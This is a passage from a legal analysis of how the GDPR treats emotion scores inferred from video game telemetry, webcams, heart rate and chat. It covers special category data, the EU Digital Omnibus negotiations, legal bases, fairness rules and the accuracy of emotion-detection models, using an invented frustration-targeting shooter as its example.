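The publisher runs the accounts behind the random identifiers in its logs. According to the AEPD guide, the data games typically collect at sign-up and afterwards includes email addresses, phone numbers, card details, purchase histories and linked social media accounts. The publisher can link the score to these details. Keeping them in a separate database under another team does not change this, because the publisher is a single controller. Even a player who never registers or buys anything leaves an IP address and a device ID. The score is personal data in all four variants of the example, including the telemetry-only variant A.

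An analytics supplier that sees only a hashed ID may still be able to work out the player's username. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that nobody can directly turn back, but the original text may be easy to guess. The guide's example of a hashed identifier combines a username with a timestamp. If the timestamp is the second in which the player signed up, a year contains 31,536,000 possibilities for each username. An ordinary graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second, so a supplier with a list of public nicknames could test a year of sign-up times for each one in a few hundredths of a second. Adding a secret key that only the publisher knows would prevent this.

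How the data travels also matters. When the supplier's software kit sends data straight from the player's device, the supplier receives an IP address with every packet, whatever the packet contains. If other games on that device use the same kit, the supplier may also be able to track the player across them. On these facts, *Breyer* and *IAB Europe* suggest that the data is personal.

A more careful studio could send the events through its own server, strip out the IP addresses, generate the codes with a secret key, change them regularly and forbid the supplier to re-identify anyone. After *EDPS v SRB*, the supplier could then plausibly argue that the score is not personal data in its hands. The publisher could not make that argument, and would still have to tell its players who receives the data. The dispute would be sharpest if the supplier's system also sent back an instruction to show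 the offer to player 7f3a. The supplier would then have singled out a player and influenced how the game treats them, on the authorities' reading, but on the Court's reading it may still be unable to identify anybody.

A score that the console computes and then deletes is still processed under the GDPR, which defines processing as any operation on personal data, including use and erasure, and sets no minimum duration. It is harder to say whether the publisher is responsible for processing on a machine it does not control, which produces data it never sees. In *IAB Europe*, the Court held that an organisation can be a controller without direct access to the data if it helps to decide why and how others process it. This suggests that the publisher can be responsible, because it wrote the code that computes the score and chose the score's purpose. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities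 covers the player but, according to a recital, not companies that provide the means for such activities.

In the shooter's case, the publisher will usually learn the result anyway. The console shows the discount only when the score passes 0.8, and buying the weapon requires a transaction on the publisher's server. The record of a discounted sale therefore shows that this account scored above 0.8 at that minute, even though the score is gone. To avoid this, the publisher would have to also give the discount at random to players who were not frustrated, which would defeat much of the purpose.

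If a game runs on an unconnected console and uses the emotion score only to make the next level easier, the publisher receives no data and has no realistic way of finding out who was playing. Such a game is probably outside the GDPR in practice, and arguably in law, much as the maker of an unconnected pulse watch is not usually the controller of its owners' pulse data. On-device processing is therefore a realistic way to avoid the GDPR when a game adapts its difficulty as *Left 4 Dead* does, but hardly ever when it uses the score to sell things to players.

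**An average over 10,000 players.** Suppose the studio's dashboard shows that players scored 0.41 on average last week. The GDPR does not apply to that average, because it is anonymous information that identifies nobody. The GDPR does apply to calculating it, because the studio first has to infer 10,000 individual scores, each of which is personal data.

Averages can also leak. Suppose the dashboard shows 0.410000 for all 10,000 players and 0.409959 for the same group after one of them deletes their account. Multiplying each average by the number of players and subtracting gives

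10,000 × 0.410000 − 9,999 × 0.409959 ≈ 0.82

which is the missing player's score. Rounded to two decimals, both averages would be 0.41 and the trick would fail. Small groups need more care, since each player counts for more.

The average also stops being harmless if the studio uses it to target individual players. The studio might find that players who lose three matches late in the evening score high for frustration on average, and show the offer to everyone who loses that way. Even if no model has scored a particular player, the studio has placed them in a group it believes to be frustrated and acted on that belief. Under the purpose and effect tests in *Nowak*, membership of the group relates to the player.

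### The Digital Omnibus and the dispute over the definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. One of the package's two proposals concerns the AI Act, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement on it on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The other would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies, and the reporting of cyber incidents, and it has moved much more slowly. It also covers sensitive data and individual rights, but those rules apply only to information that meets the definition of personal data.

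The Commission wanted to add three statements to Article 4(1). The first was that information is not personal for every holder merely because one holder can identify the person. The second was that information is not personal for a company that cannot identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use. The third was that information does not become personal for that company just because a later recipient could identify the person. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026), the Commission presented the change as taking account of *EDPS v SRB*.

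The first sentence mostly restates that judgment, but the others go further. Recital 26 considers the means of identification available to "another person" as well as to the holder. The Court also said in *EDPS v SRB* that data which looks impersonal can become personal when its holder passes it to someone who can identify the people concerned. If the shooter's supplier passed frustration scores, filed under a hashed ID, to an advertising network that could match the ID to real people, the supplier would have trouble claiming under present law that the GDPR does not apply to it. The Commission's last sentence would let the supplier make that claim, although the scores would still be personal data for the network and the publisher.

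In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in a joint opinion (Kaufmann, 2026, *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*). The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The two bodies also objected to a companion provision, Article 41a, which would let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain companies. They argued that the Commission should not decide the scope of data protection law through implementing rules.

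The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Ireland, Spain and Poland, took the opposite side. They wrote that dropping the new definition was "not a good idea" and would undermine one of the package's main simplifications. Truth on the Market complains that regulators have already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". These critics have a point, since it is odd to burden a supplier with duties towards people it cannot find. But Article 11 of the GDPR already excuses a controller from most individual requests if it can show that it cannot identify the person, unless that person supplies the missing information. The new definition would also have removed duties that do not depend on finding anyone, such as having a legal ground and keeping the data secure.

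EU laws of this kind need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate. The governments turned against the new definition early. A first compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), removed it and Article 41a on 20 February. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

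In April the presidency, the country that chairs the Council's meetings, suggested a replacement. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), reports that most delegations wanted to keep the present definition. It proposes a new Article 29a, which would move the "means reasonably likely to be used" test from the recitals into the binding text and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents anyone but the controller from identifying a person. The opinion would not directly bind companies or authorities, but it could matter more to the shooter's supplier than the wording of Article 4(1), since it would describe how thorough the pseudonymisation has to be.

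The Council took the file off its agenda at the end of June because Germany and seven other countries wanted more time to assess it, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a trade association that had lobbied for the delay. The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds new wording on pseudonymisation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

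Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, wrote that the Council only appears to leave the definition of personal data alone, while making it easier to train AI on such data. On the definition, this criticism seems too harsh, because the idea that the same data can be personal for one company and not for another comes from the Court. It would still apply if the Council had said nothing about pseudonymisation. The Council's version also avoids giving the supplier in the middle of a chain a written exemption.

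Parliament is divided, and its negotiations with the Council and Commission cannot begin until it has a position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting that position, said the reform should leave the definition of personal data alone (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). By late August members had tabled more than 1,800 amendments, and Tar (2026), in *EU lawmakers' digital simplification amendments show divide over privacy*, found them split over the definition. In October Rudl reported that Parliament expected to agree in February 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* in December 2026 that Parliament had paused its negotiations over disagreements inside its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

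## Is inferred emotion special category data?

The frustration score is personal data when the publisher holds it, but by itself it probably does not fall under Article 9, the GDPR's stricter regime for sensitive information. Some of the signals behind the score probably do, especially heart rate and chat. A studio that keeps its logs for months may also unintentionally hold sensitive data.

Article 9(1) prohibits processing personal data "revealing" someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also prohibits processing genetic data, data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data when the purpose is to identify a particular person. It does not mention emotions, moods or mental states, so emotion data gets Article 9's protection only if it falls into the biometric or health category, or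 if someone could deduce something else the article lists from it.

### Faces and voices

Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. Under recital 51, a photograph, such as a webcam picture, is biometric data only when a controller processes it with technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. Even then, Article 9 covers biometric data only if the controller processes it to identify someone.

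The emotion software in variant B, the version of the shooter that uses a webcam, typically does not use the player's face to identify them, because they have already logged in. It finds a face in the image, marks the position of the eyebrows, eyelids and mouth, and converts their movements into "action units", such as a raised eyebrow. A classifier then uses the action units to label the player "frustrated". Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga make the same point about call centres. A program may advise an agent to show more empathy because a customer sounds angry, but it does not analyse the voice to find out who is calling.

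The AEPD guide warns that a player's voice, facial features, movements, body size and eye patterns may be enough on their own to identify them. Measurements that detailed would meet the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14), which depends on what the data allows. They would not for that reason alone fall under Article 9, which depends on what the controller is doing with the data.

The same camera feed comes under Article 9 once the studio uses it to compare faces. In the case of the boy who loses three matches on his sister's account, a studio that wanted accurate scores might store a template of the sister's face, which is a set of measurements that software can compare with a new image. It could then discard any score recorded while someone else was playing. Comparing the faces is authentication, so the studio would need an Article 9 exception for it. Oddly, the rules for checking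 who was playing would then be stricter than the rules for measuring the player's frustration.

The EDPB made much the same distinction in its guidelines on video devices (3/2019). Article 9 does not apply to a shop that sorts customers by apparent age and gender to choose an advertisement, provided the system creates no templates to identify them. If the shop wants to recognise a returning customer and carry on with the same advertisement, Article 9 applies from the start. Game companies have several reasons to create identifying templates, such as face login or catching banned players who open a second account. The guide lists face images and voice samples among the data collected for player accounts, so one company may well hold both a template and an emotion score for the same person.

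The AI Act's definition of biometric data leaves out the GDPR's identification requirement, so the webcam feed in variant B can be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

### Where a bad mood becomes health data

Article 4(15) defines data concerning health as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. Under Recital 35, this includes past, current and future health, the risk of disease, and a person's "physiological or biomedical state", whatever the source. The data could therefore come from a headset or a game as well as a doctor.

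Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga rely on the word "physiological" to classify heart rate as health data, and they would treat brain activity the same way. The AEPD guide describes gaming headsets that measure electrical activity in the brain through sensors on the scalp. Some continuously track engagement, stress or fatigue so that the game can adjust its difficulty without a deliberate command from the player.

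The studio in variant C, where the input is heart rate, has a decent argument that the pulse is not health data. Recital 35 is not binding, and the article itself requires the data to reveal something about health status. A pulse of 104 during a firefight in the game shows only that the player is reacting to it. The EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, took a middle view in its 2015 advice on health apps. It said that a single pulse reading, without the person's age or sex, normally allows no conclusion about health, but that readings over time may. A headset that records the pulse in every session, for an account that includes a date of birth, is much closer to the second case. The pulse in variant C is therefore probably health data, though this is less certain than Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga suggest.

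It is much harder to fit the frustration itself into the definition. Ienca and Malgieri's broad reading, on which health data includes a healthy mental state, has some merit, since a doctor's note that a patient shows no sign of depression is plainly health data. But the note records an assessment of the patient's health, while a score of 0.82 records a reaction to losing three matches that would be normal in a perfectly healthy player. If a momentary mood were a health status, an angry restaurant review would be health data about the reviewer, and so would a large share of private messages. The guide's table of inferences also separates the two, listing stress, frustration and disappointment under "Emotions" and "physical and mental health condition" in a different row.

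How long a feeling lasts seems to matter more than what it is called. "Stressed during this match" is the same kind of data as "frustrated", but "stressed in most matches since September" starts to suggest something about a person's health. "Possible depression" is health data under any interpretation, however crude the model that produced it.

Gaming disorder is a difficult case for the games industry. The World Health Organization includes it in the ICD-11, its classification of diseases, which took effect in 2022. The diagnosis requires impaired control over gaming, giving gaming priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing despite harm, normally over at least twelve months. Game publishers can observe these symptoms unusually directly. Their logs show sessions that last until four in the morning, accounts that are deleted and then restored, and rising spending. The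 logs do not show a lost job or failed exams, so a publisher cannot diagnose anyone. But recital 35 includes information about disease risk in data concerning health, and a database flag that marks someone as a compulsive player is information about that risk.

A cautious studio would not create the flag, but it would still have the logs, from which somebody could infer much the same thing. Since 2022 the Court of Justice (CJEU) has taken a broad view of when data that allows such inferences counts as special category data.

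### What someone could deduce

The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), usually called *OT*, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of organisations receiving public money to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court held that this was enough for Article 9 to apply, even though the declarations did not include anyone's orientation and the commission had no interest in it.

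The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had proposed a narrower reading in that case. Ganado Advocates' *CJEU widens the scope of sensitive personal data under the GDPR* explains that, on this reading, data can "reveal" a fact through deduction, but data "concerning" a fact needs a more direct link to it. The article uses "concerning" for both health and sexual orientation, so the distinction would have excluded most inferences about either. The Court rejected it because it would have protected some kinds of sensitive data less than others. The Brussels law firm Van Bael & Bellis concludes in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that a company that deletes the sensitive columns from its database may still fall under Article 9 if its machine learning system uses proxies for them.

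In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), Facebook had been collecting data on its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts, a practice that Germany's competition authority had prohibited. Some of those sites and apps related to matters on Article 9's list. The CJEU also held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A visit alone may reveal such information, even if the user types nothing.

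In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court held that a customer's name, address and the medicines ordered are health data even if they point to the customer's health only with a certain degree of probability. A German pharmacist had sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued because he had not obtained valid consent to process the customers' health data. The Advocate General had thought any conclusions about the customers' health would be too speculative, since people also buy medicine for their families or to keep at home. The Court also accepted that national law may let competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR, so a rival publisher, as well as a player, could bring a claim.

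Together, the rulings make a reasonable argument for bringing emotion data under Article 9. The article can still apply when a model's output is a guess, when it is wrong, or when the studio wants it only for selling in-game weapons. Moods and play patterns allow probable conclusions about mental health, so a studio that records thousands of them is processing data that reveals health, however it labels that data.

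The reply is that the Court has relaxed how data can reveal protected information, but not which information is protected. In *Meta* the data had to allow "information falling within one of the categories" to be revealed, and the Court left the German court to check whether Facebook's data did so. In each of the three cases, the data revealed, or might have revealed, something on the list: a sexual orientation, an illness or a political opinion. Frustration is not on the list, so it can count only if it helps to reveal something that is. This seems to me the right reading of the three judgments, but how much it excludes depends on how strong the evidence for that further inference has to be.

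Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that 5% of a game's players have depression, and that 60% of them, but also 50% of everyone else, score above 0.8 after three defeats. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a player with such a score has depression is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.06

The score has moved the estimate from 5% to 6%, which hardly reveals anything. Now suppose the studio keeps three months of logs, and that a pattern of sleepless nights, abandoned matches and dwindling chat appears in 40% of players with depression and 10% of the others. The calculation becomes

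(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.17

A player with this pattern is more than three times as likely as the average player to have depression, but still probably does not have it. The Court has not set a minimum probability, so nobody can say with confidence whether 17% is enough. The chance that someone who orders hay fever tablets has hay fever is presumably far higher. But if the studio's own system writes "possible depression" next to the player's ID, the percentage no longer matters, because under *Meta* it is irrelevant whether the label is correct.

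Games can also reveal the other items on the list in an unusual way, because they can record what the player was reacting to. Fear or delight alone reveals no political opinion or sexual orientation. But a role-playing game with a webcam could record that a player smiled whenever a character of the same sex flirted with theirs, and a game set in an election could record anger at one party's speeches. These would be weak inferences, since players may be acting out a role or smiling at bad dialogue, but after *Lindenapotheke* that does not put them safely outside Article 9. The invented shooter does not have this problem, because its players react only to losing.

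### A fine over the use of an app

The most relevant enforcement decision of 2026 concerns data about who uses an app, not data about emotion. On 2 October, Norway's data protection authority, which applies the GDPR although the country is outside the EU, fined the advertising company Xandr, now part of Microsoft, 92 million kroner. Xandr had handled the automated auctions for advertising space in Grindr, a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the auctions involved at least the fact that someone was using Grindr, their advertising ID and their IP address. The authority held that this was data concerning sexual orientation and that Xandr needed explicit consent. Xandr had relied on invalid consent collected by Grindr.

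Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*, adds that Xandr argued it was only following Grindr's instructions. Rijo also reports that Xandr deleted documentation while it knew it was under investigation. The decision came nearly seven years after the complaint and covers processing that ended in April 2020. Xandr can appeal to Norway's Privacy Appeals Board.

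Under this decision, the mere fact that someone plays a particular game can be sensitive data. A record that someone plays *StartleMart*, a supermarket game for patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, would probably be sensitive because it suggests a diagnosis, even without sensor data. A record that someone plays a popular shooter suggests nothing on the GDPR's list of special categories. The authority also held that each joint controller must check for itself that the consent is valid and covers its own processing. An analytics supplier that receives players' heart rates from the shooter and helps decide how to use them therefore could not rely on the studio's consent box alone.

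The decision does not settle whether emotion itself is special category data, because the information inferred in that case was sexual orientation, which Article 9 lists. When Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank in 2022 for analysing emotion in customers' calls, it found breaches of the GDPR's ordinary rules but not of Article 9.

### Data that "approximates" a special category

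The Spanish and Belgian authorities come closest to treating emotional weakness as special category data under Article 9. In the AEPD guide, they tell companies to prohibit deriving or storing "weakness or vulnerability inferences" to tune engagement, because these "approximate special category data under Article 9". Their examples are signs of addiction and financial stress. They also want companies to limit the period a profile covers, for instance to the last three sessions, to prevent lifetime profiles.

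Data either falls under Article 9 or does not, so the prohibition does not cover data that merely "approximates" a special category. Of the two examples, signs of addiction may well be health data, since gaming disorder is a recognised diagnosis, but financial stress is not on the Article 9 list. The authorities give that list correctly elsewhere in the guide, without emotion, so they presumably chose the word "approximate" on purpose.

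In a slightly earlier passage, the authorities go further. They describe manipulative designs, including loot boxes "timed to frustration", and state that these designs infringe various GDPR requirements, "including Articles 5, 9 and 25". They do not explain which design infringes which article. A player's lawyer could quote the passage against the invented shooter, but the studio could reply that the reference to Article 9 was meant for the designs that draw on health data. The advice that most closely fits the shooter is to avoid personalised pressure, such as offers during losing streaks. The authorities base this advice on fairness and the validity of consent, and do not mention Article 9.

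The guide does not bind courts, and companies may comply in other ways if they document why their approach protects players equally well. But both authorities can investigate and fine, and a studio that stored vulnerability scores after June 2026 would struggle to claim it was unaware of the problem. The idea of approximation is also useful where the GDPR treats sensitivity as a matter of degree. Data that falls just short of special category status can still affect the balancing of interests under Article 6 and the need for an impact assessment under Article 35.

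### The four variants

The classification below assumes that the studio does nothing with the signals except calculate the score and show the offer.

| Variant | Are the signals special category data? | Is the score? | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: telemetry | No | No | Long histories may reveal gaming disorder or depression |
| B: telemetry and webcam | Probably not, unless the studio identifies or verifies faces | No | A face may reveal ethnic origin or a disability |
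| C: telemetry and heart rate | Probably, as health data | Probably not | Whether a pulse during play reveals health status |
| D: telemetry and chat | Some of them, almost certainly | Probably not | Whether one sensitive message affects the whole stream |

The answer for variant A is the most certain, at least for a single evening. It becomes less certain with every month of logs the studio keeps, and deleting the telemetry after a few sessions would remove most of the doubt.

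Variant B is less settled than the biometric definition suggests. A webcam shows skin colour, and perhaps a headscarf or a hearing aid. A viewer could deduce special category information from any of these, which is enough under *OT*. Taken literally, that would turn nearly every photograph of a person into special category data, which recital 51 was meant to prevent. The EDPB's video guidelines address this by looking at how the footage is used. Footage of someone in a wheelchair is not special category data by itself, but becomes so if the controller uses it to deduce sensitive facts. Those guidelines are older than *Meta*, in which the Court held that the controller's aim does not matter. The two are hard to reconcile, and doing so would take another judgment.

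In variant C, if the pulse is health data, then calculating a frustration score from it is processing health data, and the studio needs an exception for the calculation however the score is classified. The score's classification becomes important when the studio copies the score into a sales database and deletes the heart rates.

Chat is the hardest signal to classify because, over a season, some players will mention antidepressants, a church or a boyfriend, directly revealing facts listed in Article 9. In *Meta*, the Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. On a strict reading, this puts the entire chat log under Article 9, along with that of almost every messaging service. The guide sensibly advises filtering chat to anonymise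 anything that might reveal sensitive information, but a filter has to read a message before it can remove it. The sound of a player's voice, like an image of their face, counts as biometric data under Article 9 only if the studio uses it to identify them.

### What changes if Article 9 applies

A company that processes special category data needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 as well as an ordinary legal ground under Article 6. The Norwegian authority found that Xandr had neither. The exceptions do not include legitimate interests or the performance of a contract, the two grounds a game company would most like to rely on.

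Most of the ten exceptions are unrelated to selling games. They cover employment and social security law, emergencies in which a person cannot consent, non-profit bodies with political, religious or trade union aims, legal claims, substantial public interests laid down in law, health care, public health, and archiving, research and statistics. The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" seems more likely to cover chat, but in *Meta* the Court limited it to data that people have deliberately chosen to make accessible to an unlimited number of others. A player who streams a match to the public might meet that test, but one who swears at four teammates on a voice channel does not.

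That leaves explicit consent, which requires an express statement from the player, so plugging in the headset or starting a match is not enough. In variant C, the studio would have to show something like "Use my heart rate to estimate when I am frustrated and choose offers for me", with a box to tick, and let people who refuse carry on playing. Studios would probably be reluctant to ask this so openly. The requirement is easy to meet for a game such as *Nevermind*, where the player wants the game to react to their pulse.

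If inferred emotion is special category data, other rules apply too. Article 35 requires an impact assessment for large-scale processing of such data, however many of the EDPB's warning signs are present. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with it. The maximum fine for breaching Article 9 is the same as for breaching Article 6.

#### The exceptions in the Digital Omnibus

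The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add two exceptions to Article 9, neither of which is about emotion. A new point (k) would allow special category data to be processed to develop and operate AI systems. According to EDRi, the Council's first compromise draft would require companies to take measures to avoid collecting such data, remove it if they find it, and protect it if removal would take disproportionate effort. EDRi objects that sensitive data could still remain in AI systems. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality. In October, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that, according to White, still aims to streamline AI training.

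The exception would do little for the studio in variant C, because a company that builds a model to read heart rates collects them on purpose and can hardly show that it took measures to avoid them. But in variant D, a studio that trains a frustration model on chat does not want to know whether anyone takes antidepressants, and could rely on point (k) for the messages its filter missed. Although the exception was written with stray data in mind, it would then make it easier to build a model that infers emotion from text.

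A new point (l) would allow biometric verification when the means of verification are under the player's control, for example a face template stored on their own phone. The Council's draft narrows this to one-to-one comparison and requires a basis in EU or national law. Point (l) would help a studio offer face login or check that the sister, not the brother, is playing. It would not cover inferring frustration from the same face, which in most cases needs no exception.

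The AI half of the Omnibus would also let companies process special category data to detect bias in AI systems, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, which reports that Parliament backed the text by 423 votes to 57. A studio could use this permission to check whether its webcam model mistakes the resting faces of some ethnic groups for anger. It would have to collect data on its players' ethnic origin, which is more sensitive in law than data on their inferred emotions.

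## What the GDPR's ordinary rules require, and whether they work

Variant A of the invented shooter infers frustration from telemetry alone. The frustration score is personal data but, for a single evening's play, almost certainly not special category data, so the player's protection comes from the GDPR's ordinary rules. Several of these would stop the discounted weapon from appearing if applied honestly. But most rely on the studio to describe its purposes truthfully, or on the player to notice something the game does not show.

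### Legal basis

Under Article 6, the studio needs a legal ground before it calculates the score. Only three of the six grounds are realistic for a game company: necessity for a contract, legitimate interests and consent.

The contract ground covers processing that the studio needs to deliver what the player signed up for. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, and it doubted that even Facebook's personalised content met that standard. The shooter can run matches and sell weapons without inferring players' emotions, so the inference probably doesn't meet it.

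To rely on legitimate interests, the studio must have a lawful interest, the processing must be strictly necessary for it, and the player's interests must not outweigh it. Selling more weapons can qualify, because the CJEU accepted that a purely commercial interest may be lawful in *KNLTB* (C-621/22, 2024), a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors. Necessity is harder to show, since the studio could offer the same discount to everyone or at random times. The balance of interests probably goes against the studio too. In *Meta*, the Court held that users of a free service cannot reasonably expect the operator to use their data to personalise advertising without their consent. Players have even less reason to expect a shop that reacts to their losing streaks.

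The remaining legal basis is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The AEPD guide recommends it for optional personalisation, behavioural advertising and anything beyond what players reasonably expect. The studio should ask about monetisation separately from basic telemetry and make refusing as easy as accepting. It should not use prompts such as "Decline and lose rewards?" or withhold core gameplay from people who refuse. The guide is not entirely consistent, because a later passage on the right to object treats legitimate interests as a common basis for personalisation. A studio's lawyers would surely quote that passage, but it describes what companies do without recommending it.

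Consent also has a weakness specific to emotion data. Players give it while calm, when they install the game, but it still applies after three defeats, when they may be least able to resist an offer. The right to withdraw consent does not help much, since few people open the privacy menu during a losing streak.

Training a model is a separate use of data from scoring players with it, and needs its own legal ground. Critics call the Digital Omnibus's looser rules on AI training a blanket permission, according to netzpolitik.org's overview page *Digitaler Omnibus*. A studio that relied on such rules to train its frustration model would still need a legal ground for scoring each player.

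### Fairness and purpose

Article 5 requires personal data processing to be fair but does not define fairness. The EDPB's guidelines on data protection by design (4/2019) say that companies should not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. The AEPD guide applies this idea to games, warning against offers during losing streaks. It also tells companies to avoid monetisation mechanics that "track frustration or cognitive bias" or try to exploit specific weaknesses, because these may amount to manipulative profiling.

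Together, these two pieces of advice describe the shooter's offer almost exactly. The authorities object to selling on the basis of frustration, but not to measuring it in general. For instance, the guide allows studios to analyse frustration patterns in playtests with children to improve the design.

Data protection authorities can enforce the fairness rule. In 2023, Ireland's authority fined TikTok 345 million euros, partly because pop-ups had nudged children towards public accounts. Anyone could screenshot those pop-ups, but an investigator would need the studio's code or logs to show what triggered the shooter game's discount. No court has yet decided whether an offer timed to a player's bad mood is unfair under the GDPR.

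Purpose limitation is more specific. A company must state its purposes before it collects data and may not later use the data in an incompatible way. The guide rejects purposes such as "improving the game" and accepts those such as "balancing difficulty". In one of its examples, a studio notices which game mode a player likes and offers a matching cosmetic item. If the studio collected the data only to balance the game, the offer may be unlawful without new consent.

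This rule works best against studios that find a new use for data they have already collected. A studio that plans the offers from the start can avoid the objection about reuse by listing "choosing offers based on how you play" in its first privacy notice. Whether it has a legal ground and whether the processing is fair would remain difficult questions.

The guide also recommends that companies supplying profiling tools strictly separate data collected for safety or matchmaking from data collected for monetisation. This technical barrier does not depend on the wording of a notice. In the invented frustration model, one of the two inputs is the number of defeats in a row, which the game already records for matchmaking. The barrier would prevent the model from using that record, so the studio would have to log defeats a second time for sales purposes and explain why.

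### Minimisation and short profiles

Data minimisation means processing only the data that the purpose requires. For monetisation, the AEPD guide suggests using recent spending and rough progress in the game rather than full click histories, detailed timings or raw chat. It also recommends deleting old logs automatically.

The guide's three-session limit on profiles guards against slow inferences such as compulsive play, but it does little to stop a company inferring frustration. The invented model needs only two numbers from the last few matches, so it would easily comply. A studio could even present it as a good example of data minimisation, because the rule limits how much data a company uses but does little to address how revealing a small amount can be.

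Processing data on the player's own device, the guide's preferred approach, has a similar limit. It keeps raw telemetry off the publisher's servers and reduces the harm from a data breach, but it does not change which offer the player sees or when.

### How accurate are emotion scores?

Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, having regard to the purpose of the processing. A frustration score is harder to check than an email address because it has to be compared with what the player felt, and the only evidence of that is usually the player's own report or an observer's rating. Yannakakis and Melhart add that models built on gameplay data do not necessarily work for other players or other games, so a good result in one test is weak evidence that a model will work in the next game.

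Published results depend heavily on the question asked. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis, 2025) tested whether general-purpose models could label changes in engagement in 80 minutes of footage from 20 first-person shooters, which people had already annotated. Across more than 2,400 experiments with different models, prompts and inputs, the models generally fell short of the human annotations. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and today's are much stronger, so the result is more useful as a sign of how hard the task is than as a measure of current performance.

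Voice models face a similar problem outside the laboratory. Entrants in a contest at the 2025 Interspeech conference had to sort natural speech from podcasts into eight emotions. The best single system in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, by Tiantian Feng and colleagues (2025), beat more than 95% of submissions with a macro-F1 of just over 0.4. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones.

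Models do better on narrower questions. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Game-Play Frustration Detection from Speech* (2021), Song and colleagues trained a model only to separate frustrated from non-frustrated speech during play. It identified 89.9% of cases correctly, averaged over the two groups. In *From Pixels to Affect* (2019), Makantasis, Liapis and Yannakakis used 50 videos of a survival shooter to predict, from the screen alone, whether the player's arousal was high or low. Their average accuracy was over 78%.

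Even perfect software would have some difficulty inferring emotion from faces, because people's expressions often don't match their feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the research on facial expressions and concluded that the link between expression and feeling is weak. Adults scowl in roughly 30% of the cases in which they are angry, and they also scowl when concentrating or confused. A model that recognised every scowl and read it as anger would miss most angry people and flag some who were only concentrating.

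#### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a model with a respectable score can be wrong about most of the players it flags. Suppose the shooter has 1,000,000 sessions, players are frustrated in 10% of them, and the model is right 80% of the time for frustrated and calm players alike. It flags 80% of the 100,000 frustrated sessions, which makes 80,000 true flags. It also wrongly flags 20% of the 900,000 calm sessions, which makes 180,000 false ones. The share of flags that are right is

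80,000 / (80,000 + 180,000) ≈ 0.31

If the model were right 90% of the time, about as often as the speech model above, half of its flags would be correct. At 95%, about 68% would be. The studio could also act only on higher scores, which would reduce false flags but miss more frustrated players.

The same calculation shows a provable error. Developers often train a model on equal numbers of frustrated and calm examples so that it learns both. On such a training set, 80% of this model's flags would be correct, so it might store a probability of 0.8 for a flagged player. Among the shooter's real players, the probability is 0.31. The stored number would then be wrong, even as an estimate. A regulator could check this with a short survey of flagged players, without having to determine what any one of them felt.

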